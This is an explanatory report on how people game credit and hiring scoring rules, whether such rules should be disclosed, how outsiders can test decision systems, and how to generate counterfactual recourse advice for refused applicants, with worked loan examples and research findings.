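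Decision makers have a reason to fear that people who understand a rule may manipulate it. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who could receive social benefits. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

The Kenyan experiment measured this kind of damage directly, by comparing what the app paid each participant with what it should have paid, given the person's real income or other characteristic. The comparison covered standard rules, which assume that behaviour will stay the same, and rules designed to resist gaming. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) for all characteristics combined, from the 2025 version.

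| Type of rule | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to resist gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules increased the error by 23%. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed gaming-resistant one would increase the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. In the 2020 version, which used fewer characteristics and much less data, this second figure was about 8%. Both 2025 estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

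To design the resistant rules, Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard each behaviour was to change, using the weeks when the app paid for one behaviour at a time. In its simplest form, their model is:

behaviour under the rule = normal behaviour + β / c

Here β is the reward for one more action and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 / 0.035). Calls were harder to change, with a c of 0.480, so a reward of 0.625 cents would add only about one call. The resistant rule cut the weight on texts sent to 0.107 cents, reducing the predicted change to about 3 texts, and left the weight on calls almost unchanged.

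Gaming a scoring rule does damage because people differ in how easily they can do it. If everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the app could fully correct for the change. But Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A disclosed rule therefore rewards skill at gaming as well as the characteristic the decision maker wants to find.

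Phone habits are close to a worst case for disclosure. They meet all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a valid gaming defence, since people can easily change them without becoming any richer. Paying off a debt does not meet all four, so the 23% figure should not be applied to a score based on income and debts.

Secrecy also gives lenders less protection against the people they most need to stop. The Kenyan paper quotes a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Few honest applicants would go to that trouble. Lenders often respond to gaming by refitting their secret rules to new data, so what an honest applicant has learned may soon be out of date.

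### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

Hiding a rule can also increase a lender's own errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a lender that already uses a gaming-resistant rule, f, and is deciding whether to publish it. If it does, applicants adjust their applications to f. If it does not, they study the results of people they know, form an estimate of the rule, f̂, and adjust to that instead. The *price of opacity* is the difference between the lender's error rates in the two cases:

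price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

A positive price means that secrecy makes the lender less accurate. The result depends on the applicants whose outcome changes with what they know, a group the paper calls the *enlargement set*, E. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in E would be approved under the published rule and refused under the hidden one. Secrecy is bound to raise the error rate if

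P(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁

P(E) is the share of applicants in E, err(f\*, f\*) is the lowest error rate that any published rule of the same type could achieve, and ε₁ is how much the error rate of the lender's rule, when published, exceeds that minimum. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error rate of the lender's rule when published.

Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and 12% of applicants are in E, meaning they would be approved if the rule were published but refused if it were hidden. At most 5% of all applicants can be wrongly approved under the published rule, so at least 7% of all applicants are in E and deserve their loans. Hiding the rule corrects the decision for at most 5% and wrongly refuses at least 7%, which raises the error rate from 5% to at least 7%.

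E can be large even when applicants' estimates are good. People who adjust their applications usually do just enough to pass, so many end up close to the cut-off, where a slight misjudgement leads to a refusal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so secrecy can still do harm when E is smaller. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made the lender more accurate.

The Kenyan experiment looks like one of those cases, although it measured errors in dollars. The gaming-resistant rules had a typical error of $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when shown. This result probably differs from the theorem because the rules resist gaming in different ways. Ghalme and colleagues' lender raises its standard because it expects everyone to adjust, so a creditworthy applicant who doesn't know how to adjust may fall short. The Kenyan rules mainly reduced the weight on behaviours that were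 easy to change, and they worked well for people who carried on as normal. Lenders and applicants who cite the theorem therefore need to know which kind of rule the lender uses.

The theorem also assumes that people respond perfectly to a published rule, and the college application study is a reason to doubt that they do. Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that a lender can lose accuracy when applicants misread published weights, if the misreading causes more creditworthy than uncreditworthy applicants to fall short. Publishing a rule that few people can use would bring only part of the benefit the theorem predicts.

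Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US website where people lend to one another, to simulate how much accuracy a lender loses by hiding its scoring rule. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of past decisions and changed her application accordingly. When applicants had few examples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than any real borrower could collect from friends. The simulation based its "correct" decisions on Prosper's own risk scores, so it does not show how many more borrowers would have defaulted.

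Prosper's data also recorded social connections between users, so the researchers could simulate what each person could learn from her contacts. One user would have been approved if she had left her application alone. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused. Another needed only a small change to be approved, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that the change would cost more than the loan was worth.

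## How to test a decision system from outside

A refused borrower can learn more from a test that changes only one feature of her application than from comparing it with her friends' applications. Those differ from hers in many ways at once, so she cannot tell which difference mattered. One person can run such a test by submitting altered applications, and many people can pool their results to look for patterns. The organisation that runs the system can also answer questions about what the system would decide if a file were changed.

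### Changing one feature

The applicant in this report's loan example scored 10 against a cut-off of 40, with debt payments at 30% of her income. If she sends the same application with only the payments changed, to 20%, she scores 40 and the lender approves it. The formula always gives the same file the same score, so this single pair proves that debt payments affected her result, though not that they affect everyone's. An applicant with twice her income and the same other figures would score 90 with payments at 30%, and would get the loan at either level.

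Getting the same answer twice proves much less. With payments at 25% she would score 25, and the lender would refuse her again. She might conclude that debt doesn't matter, when in fact she hadn't changed it enough. If the lender disclosed its scores, she would see the rise from 10 to 25 and know that debt does matter.

A job applicant ran a test of this kind on iTutorGroup, three linked companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She applied in early 2020 with her real birth date, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she reapplied with the same information but a more recent birth date, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview, according to HR Dive's report on the complaint.

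She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, and the agency sued in May 2022. The EEOC (2022) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women 55 or older and men 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the complaint alleged only a simple age cut-off, which needs no AI. Many news reports nonetheless called it an AI case.

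The applicant's two applications were strong evidence that her birth date mattered, but she could not tell from them where the cut-off was or that men had a different one. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) attributes the EEOC's success to its ability to compare results across many applicants, which would be one way to find both cut-offs.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. iTutorGroup denied them and also argued that its tutors were contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to investigate the tutors' employment status first and the software's rejections second, but they settled before the second stage. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), the companies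 admitted no wrongdoing. They paid $365,000 and may not screen US tutors by age or ask for their birth dates before making an offer.

The alleged rule also shows how a careful test can miss a factor that affects the decision. If a 40-year-old woman had sent two applications that differed only in sex, both would have passed. At 65, both would have failed. Only an applicant between 55 and 59 could have discovered with this test that sex made a difference.

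### When the same application can get different answers

One pair of applications is not enough if the answers vary for reasons other than the difference being tested. Recruiters disagree, stronger candidates apply on some days than on others, and some software is inconsistent. For example, some recruitment platforms gave Privacy International different scores for identical CVs. A tester can check for this by sending the same application twice. If the answers differ, she needs many pairs.

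Suppose she sends a pair of applications to each of 20 employers. The two are identical except that one gives a graduation year of 1991 and the other 2011. Twelve employers treat both applications alike. The other eight offer an interview only for the application with the later year.

The 12 matching pairs do not favour either year, so the calculation uses only the eight that differ. If the year had no effect, each of those eight would be as likely to favour 1991 as 2011, like a coin toss. The chance that all eight favour 2011 is (1/2)⁸. Doubling it allows for the equally surprising result in which all eight favour 1991:

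p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 2/256 ≈ 0.008

A result this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests if the year made no difference. Statisticians call this a sign test. The evidence weakens quickly if some pairs differ in the opposite direction.

| Differing pairs that favour 2011 | Differing pairs that favour 1991 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.289 |

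Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Five pairs with differing answers cannot meet that standard, even if all five differ in the same direction, because the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. A tester therefore needs at least six such pairs. If graduation year changes the answer for only one employer in ten, she would have to send about 60 pairs to expect six with differing answers.

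She should also fix the number of pairs in advance, because if she keeps adding pairs until the result looks significant, she will eventually get that result by luck. Choosing at random which application in each pair goes first prevents a preference for earlier applications from biasing the result. If she tests 20 irrelevant features at the 0.05 significance level, she can expect about one false positive.

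Even with a very low p-value, she could not tell which of the eight employers cared about the year, because one or two of the pairs could have differed by chance. The test supports a claim about the employers as a group. To make a claim about one of them, she would need to send that employer repeated pairs, which few applicants could do without being noticed.

Researchers can test employers on a much larger scale by sending made-up applications. Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Tests like these measure an employer's whole process, so they cannot separate the effect of its software from that of its recruiters.

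### Patterns that no single applicant could see

Bommasani and colleagues studied the software's role directly, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The agreement under which they obtained the records gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

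Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read. Recruiters could still have considered some applicants who were not recommended.

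The researchers first compared racial groups using the EEOC's *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so pymetrics passed, as it had in an earlier analysis by its own researchers.

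An overall figure can hide large gaps in individual jobs. In the invented example below, equal numbers of Black and white people apply for each job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Job B | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

Job A fails the four-fifths test, but the combined figures pass comfortably. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each pymetrics position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. The failing positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates.

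Guidance on New York City's hiring software law lets a vendor combine data from several employers for its bias audit. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this guidance overlooks the difference between overall and position-level results. An applicant could therefore read a clean published audit and still be applying for a job whose own results would fail.

Failing the test is a reason to investigate an employer, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. It is also weak evidence about any one person. Black candidates sent 39,986 applications to the positions that failed the test for them, and the models would have recommended another 11,513 of these if they had selected Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group. Nobody can tell from the data which applications those were. Only about 40% of applicants disclosed their race, so the researchers expect they undercounted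 the affected applications.

Bommasani and colleagues also tracked people who applied for several jobs. Of those who applied for four, 10% received no recommendation. If every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants and the decisions were unrelated, that figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). The researchers then made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than unrelated decisions would produce. They did not find this excess in the data from the 83,000 made-up applications, where employers seem to have decided independently.

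One likely cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same results. In addition, 42 models were each used for positions at more than one company. A person who applied within that period for two positions that shared a model would get the same score both times. She might think she had two chances and that two employers had independently agreed about her.

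Applicants would struggle to discover such patterns by pooling their own results. Rejected applicants have more reason to volunteer their data than those hired, so the pooled results would make any system look harsh. Volunteers also differ in qualifications as well as race or age, so a gap between groups would be harder to attribute to race or age than a gap between two matched applications. Pooling works better when every volunteer sends a matched pair of applications.

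The researchers also asked pymetrics to run an experiment that only the vendor could do, scoring a random sample of applicants with models for jobs they had never applied for. This produced results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, including people pymetrics had rejected for every job they sought. Few people can apply for hundreds of jobs, so the researchers also simulated applications to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. People had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

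### How much a few queries can reveal

If the organisation cooperated, a person could test changes to her own file in the same way. How much she learned would depend on the system's rule and on whether she saw scores or only decisions.

The applicant in the loan example can find all the weights with four queries if the lender reports scores. Her own file scores 10. Adding $1,000 of income makes it 12, cutting debt payments by one percentage point makes it 13, and adding a year in the job makes it 20, so the weights are 2, −3 and 10. If the lender reports only approvals and refusals, she can still find how far her debt payments have to fall. She needs at most five queries to find that 20% is the highest whole percentage that passes, if she tries a value in the middle of the remaining range each time.

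This works because each feature adds the same number of points whatever the rest of the file contains. When features interact, she has to test combinations of them. For example, every feature might be a yes-or-no fact, and the rule might treat each combination differently.

| Yes-or-no features | Possible files | Share that 50 queries can test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | All |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.9% |
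| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.005% |

Some simpler rules also take too many queries to work out in practice. If features interact only in pairs, working out the full rule for 20 features from scores takes 211 queries: one for the starting file, 20 for single changes and 190 for pairs of changes. Features with many possible values, such as income, require more queries.

Huang and Grote show how this affects someone who suspects discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and reject her again if she changes only her race or only her sex, yet offer her an interview if she changes both. If she tested race and sex only separately, she would wrongly conclude that the employer had not discriminated. With four such characteristics, each changed or left alone, there are 15 combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023.

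Stewart argues that a person can challenge a decision without knowing the whole rule, as long as she finds one change to the input that should not affect the outcome but does. Stewart estimates that a standard set of tests for race, sex, age and disability would take 10 to 15 queries. That is a reasonable number for finding the effect of a single characteristic, but finding no effect in 15 queries would be weak evidence that the system treats people fairly.

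### Proposals for a right to what-if queries

Applicants can already send in altered applications, but doing so is risky. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision. Many websites also forbid false accounts in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the main federal computer crime law. The site's owner can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

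If people had a right to make what-if queries, they could test a decision system without deceiving anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already support such a right. Huang and Grote propose a limited number of queries in response to the weaknesses of counterfactual explanations. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the organisation chooses which one to send. Under their proposal, the person would choose what to test.

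Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests for low-skill service jobs. With what-if queries, he could have checked whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If the employer had chosen the explanation, it might have mentioned his work experience instead, which could have been equally true but of no use to him. But Huang and Grote suspect that he might not have realised his condition was relevant to the test. They therefore suggest that case workers, who know the system and have seen earlier disputes, should help people decide how to use their queries.

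Under Stewart's more detailed version, called *counterfactual interrogation*, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. The organisation would have to run them on the same version of the system used for the original decision and return a score, a measure of uncertainty and a percentile ranking for each. If a change turned a rejection into an acceptance, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she would be entitled to an appeal in which the organisation had to justify the difference. These rules would apply even if an employee had made the final decision.

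Stewart illustrates the idea with Maria, an invented 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when the cut-off is 0.60.

| Change to Maria's application | New score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Name from "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

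The graduation year gives Maria the strongest case, because it reveals her age. The new name changes both her apparent sex and ethnicity, so she would need two more queries to separate them. The last two changes are less convincing, since an employer could reply that they describe different technical skills. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which versions are equivalent and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

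To support the proposal, Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Challengers who obtained evidence about how the system behaved won or settled 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap is weak evidence of what a new right would achieve, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove and, as Stewart acknowledges, challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. A single researcher also classified all the cases, and counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are better able to do.

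One objection from organisations is the gaming argument discussed in earlier sections. Stewart answers it with the history of fair housing tests in the United States, where civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords and sellers since 1968 without causing widespread gaming. The comparison works well for queries about race or age, since learning that race matters does not show a tester how to get a flat. It is less reassuring for features that applicants can easily stage, because a borrower who learns the debt threshold may have learned how to get a loan.

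Another objection is that someone could use the model's answers to copy it or infer private information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote accept that preventing this requires a limit on queries, even though a lower limit makes useful evidence harder to find. Stewart argues that nobody could reconstruct a complex model from 50 queries. That limit would not protect a simple formula like the one in the loan example, where four queries were enough to find the weights.

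People could also combine their allowances, which would give a hundred applicants 5,000 queries. Stewart suggests monitoring for groups that submit identical sequences of queries. But rejected applicants checking together for discrimination might do the same, and Stewart also wants testers to share their findings and bring class actions.

The cost of testing is uncertain. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because US consumers file only about 8 million credit report disputes a year among 200 million people with active credit. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, and Stewart estimates on that basis that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. This estimate is probably too low, because a credit bureau mostly has to check a record, while a lender would have to keep old versions of its model running and defend contested results. Huang and Grote,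 whose case workers would add further cost, leave open how much is acceptable.

What-if queries also have a weakness that secret applications do not, because the organisation knows when someone is testing it. A dishonest company could return harmless answers to common test queries and keep discriminating against real applicants, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes penalties, mandatory logs and unannounced checks by regulators using unusual queries. The applicant to iTutorGroup did not face this problem, because the software could not identify her second application as a test.

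## How to work out what change would reverse a decision

What-if queries can show a refused applicant which features matter. Before she acts, she also needs to know how large a change would reverse the decision and which change would be easiest for her to make. In the loan example, she scored 10 against a cut-off of 40. She could gain the missing 30 points by earning $15,000 more a year, by cutting her debt payments from 30% to 20% of her income, or by staying in her job for another three years.

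She can work this out on paper because the formula has three features and known weights. Researchers have developed search methods for larger models, but these need either access to the model or far more queries than an applicant is likely to get, so a lender or an auditor would have to run them for her.

### Searching for the nearest approved file

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. To find the smallest change that would be enough, a computer looks for an altered file, x′, that minimises

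λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the altered file's score, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between the two files. The first term penalizes missing the target score. The computer keeps raising λ, the weight on that penalty, until the altered file's score is close enough to y′.

Dollars, percentages and years have no common unit, so the answer depends on how d combines them. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and add up the results. A change counts as small if people in the data often differ by that much. The table applies this to the loan example with invented deviations.

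| Change | Size | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More income | $15,000 | $12,000 | 1.25 |
| Lower debt payments | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 2.00 |
| More time in the job | 3 years | 3 years | 1.00 |

By this measure, the nearest approved file is the one with three more years in the job. If the deviation for income were $20,000, the distance for income would fall to 0.75 and the search would recommend a pay rise instead. The advice therefore depends partly on who else is in the lender's data.

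A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When they used ordinary squared distance, the "nearest" files included one with a grade average of −1.6 and another with 8.4. With the weighted distance, the search changed only the students' exam scores and, for the Black students, their race. A student cannot change their race to white, but the result does reveal that the network used race.

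### Limiting the search to possible actions

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* restricts the search to things a person can do. It looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with file x. It can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, losing a doctorate or holding a fraction of a credit card. For models that add up weighted features, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second in the paper's experiments. If a search without this guarantee finds no action, it may have missed one.

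The paper suggests that lenders include a list of such actions, which it calls a *flipset*, in their refusal letters. In its invented example, the applicant can choose whichever item suits her, such as going from five credit cards to three or reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

A(x) can also include a deadline. If the applicant in the loan example wants to borrow within a year, she can add at most one year in her job, which earns her 10 points. She could then reach the cut-off by reducing her debt payments to 23% of her income, since 80 − 69 + 30 = 41.

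### Allowing for side effects

These searches assume that a person can change one feature while everything else stays the same. That is impossible in the loan example, because raising the applicant's income also lowers the percentage of it that goes to debt payments. If she earns $8,000 more and still pays $12,000 a year on her debts, the payments fall to 25% of her income and she scores 96 − 75 + 20 = 41. The recommended raise of $15,000 was almost twice what she needed.

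Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent. They argue that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build. They also argue that assuming independence is sensible when someone uses the explanation to check their file for mistakes, since a typing error in one field does not usually alter the others.

For people who want advice, *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching for the *intervention* that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest approved file. An intervention is an action, and the search takes its consequences into account. In the paper's example, a lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so the total is $200,000. The nearest approved files have either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, with the other figure unchanged.

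Suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Her balance is then 0.3 × $75,000 plus $2,500 that her salary does not explain. If her salary rises to $85,000 and the unexplained part stays the same, her balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000. Her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If the applicant in the loan example gets her extra $8,000 by moving to a new employer, she loses the 20 points for time in her job and scores only 21. She would need about $14,000 more to make up for the move. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice from a nearest-file search is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others.

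Causal advice needs reliable information about how the features affect one another, which lenders rarely have. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A probabilistic method needs just a diagram of which features affect which, but it offers only a high chance of success.

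### People who cannot reach approval

Some people can do nothing to get approved. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a lender that records only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Neither answer can change from yes to no. In the paper's invented data, 42 people answer yes to both, of whom 27 default and 15 repay, so the most accurate rule refuses all 42, whatever they do.

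To find such cases in real models, Kothari and colleagues list every version of a person's file that the person could reach and run the model on each one. On three public credit datasets, they tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and two more complex models, each built from many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused applicants who had no route to approval.

| Credit data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
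|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as growing younger. An applicant who cares for a relative full time, for example, may be unable to earn more.

The share of refused applicants with no route to approval can vary widely even between models of the same kind. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, repeated the exercise on the same data and got identical figures for logistic regression and random forests. But for XGBoost on the FICO data, they found a share of 53.1%, compared with 22.3% in the earlier study, probably because the two teams' XGBoost models had different settings. Kothari and colleagues observed that some settings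 can greatly change how many people have no route to approval without making a model less accurate.

Ordinary search methods can hide the problem by recommending impossible changes. In Kothari and colleagues' FICO test, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people the XGBoost model refused. For example, a program that handles each feature separately could tell someone to have a longer credit history without getting any older. Some of this advice would be hard to recognize as impossible, because about 27% of people were told to change five or more features at once.

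A lender can sometimes rule out dead ends without running the model on every reachable file. Suppose its data includes 1,000 people who repaid, and 60 of them had files that a particular applicant could reach. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 60 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one file within her reach. Kothari and colleagues prove this in general: a model offers a person recourse if

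share of good borrowers it refuses < share of good borrowers whose files she could reach

Lenders can also choose between models by how many people each leaves without recourse. On the FICO data, the XGBoost model and the random forest ranked borrowers about equally well, but the random forest left more people without recourse. A lender that chose XGBoost would therefore lose little predictive performance, and it could learn more about who repays. Lenders normally see whether people repay only if they lend to them, so they never learn which of the permanently refused applicants were good risks.

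### Reasons that do not help

US lenders must give reasons for a refusal, but an accurate reason may not tell the applicant what to change. An explanation has *recourse validity* if changing what it cites could reverse the decision. Cheon and colleagues tested this for lists of reasons chosen by SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. Each list named the four features with the highest estimated contributions, since four is the most that US guidance recommends.

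The table shows the results for logistic regression. The second column gives the share of refused people who could get approved by changing a single feature, which is the most any such list could achieve.

| Credit data | One change could be enough | SHAP list named such a feature | LIME list named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0% | 8.3% |
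| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the FICO data, SHAP identified a useful feature for only about 55% of the people who had one. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised its overall figure from 22.7% to just 29.7%. The results apply most directly to lenders that choose reasons with SHAP or LIME. The commentary on US credit rules also allows lenders to compare an applicant's points with an average, and those that do might do better or worse.

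Naming a useful feature can still mislead someone who does not know how far, or in which direction, to change it. One applicant in the Give Me Some Credit data was using 99% of her available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved her at 66%, but not at 55%, and then again below about 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get a loan only by earning at least $581 less. A letter that cited income would almost certainly have led that person to try to earn more.

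Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by their *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

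The score is the share of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval, regardless of how hard those changes are. In the loan example, if debt payments can take any whole percentage from 0 to 100, 21 of the 100 possible changes lead to approval, so debt scores 0.21. If the applicant can stay in her job for up to 40 years in total, 36 of the 38 possible increases lead to approval, so time in the job scores 0.95. The lender's letter would therefore rank staying in the job for at least three more years above paying off a debt. Cheon and colleagues describe a version of the score that accounts for difficulty, but the lender would have to know how hard each change is for the applicant.

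They would also withhold explanations from people who have no recourse and alert developers or regulators instead. This would avoid false hope, but it would conflict with the US requirement to give every refused borrower reasons and could hide evidence from people who want to contest a decision. A lender could avoid both problems by sending the actual reasons and the possible actions as separate lists.

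### Advice that stops working

Following advice takes time, and the lender may change its rule in the meantime. More accurate advice saves the applicant effort but leaves less margin for such a change. Suppose the applicant in the loan example gets her $8,000 raise, but the lender increases its cut-off to 50 before she reapplies. Her score of 41 is no longer enough. Cutting her debt payments to 20% would also have failed, because her score would have been exactly 40. Earning $15,000 more would still have worked, because the higher income would also have lowered her debt percentage, bringing her score to about 64.

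Robust methods deliberately leave such a margin. They assume that the model's weights may change within set limits and look for an action that would work in the worst case. If the penalty for each percentage point of debt might rise from 3 to 4, the applicant would need to reduce her payments to 15% of her income instead of 20%, because 80 − (4 × 15) + 20 = 40. That cut is 50% larger than the one she would need if the penalty stayed at 3, and the penalty might never rise.

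In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods designed to withstand such changes. They generated advice for a neural network trained on German credit data, then checked whether it worked on a second network trained on a corrected version of the data. One method, LARR, succeeded every time on both networks. The others succeeded between 34% and 76% of the time on the second network, though four of them had succeeded at least 92% of the time on the first. A corrected data set is only a rough stand-in for a lender's new customers, so these figures are weak evidence of how long advice lasts in practice.

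The lender could protect the applicant more simply by promising to judge her by the old rule if she completes the recommended change within, say, six months. The lender would then bear the cost if it changed its rule in the meantime.

### Better scores without better chances of repayment

An action can raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. Time in a job, for example, may predict repayment because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If so, an applicant who turns down a better job to gain another 10 points for staying in her current one is no more likely to repay, and she may be worse off.

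Advice of this kind can also stop working when many people follow it. If many applicants stay in their jobs only to improve their scores, time in the job will become a weaker sign of reliability. The lender's next model will give it less weight, and people still following the old advice will be refused. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. For a loan, that would favour paying off debt over waiting to build up time in a job.

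This restriction protects lenders from gaming and borrowers from loans they cannot repay. It is less fair to an applicant who would have repaid but whose score was too low. Her actual risk is already low, so an easy change that corrects her score may be what she needs. But a lender cannot easily tell her apart from someone who is gaming the score. The lender would also need to know what causes repayment, which is harder to establish than what predicts it.

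### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models that are about equally accurate overall can still disagree about the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. An applicant who follows advice based on one model may therefore still be rejected if the lender switches to another model or she applies to a different lender.

Jabbari (2026) measured how much harder it is to satisfy all the models at once in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, using German credit data and 24 linear models. Each person could change her file by at most the equivalent of moving one feature two standard deviations. On average, 92.5% of people could satisfy a given model within that limit. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model if allowed a different action for each, and 57.2% could do so with a single action. When the limit was raised to five standard deviations, 99.7% succeeded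 with a single action, but few real borrowers could change that much.

Jabbari's method searches for a single action in rounds. In each round, it picks an action, then gives more weight to the models that score that action lowest before searching again. The aim is to raise the lowest score any model gives the action.

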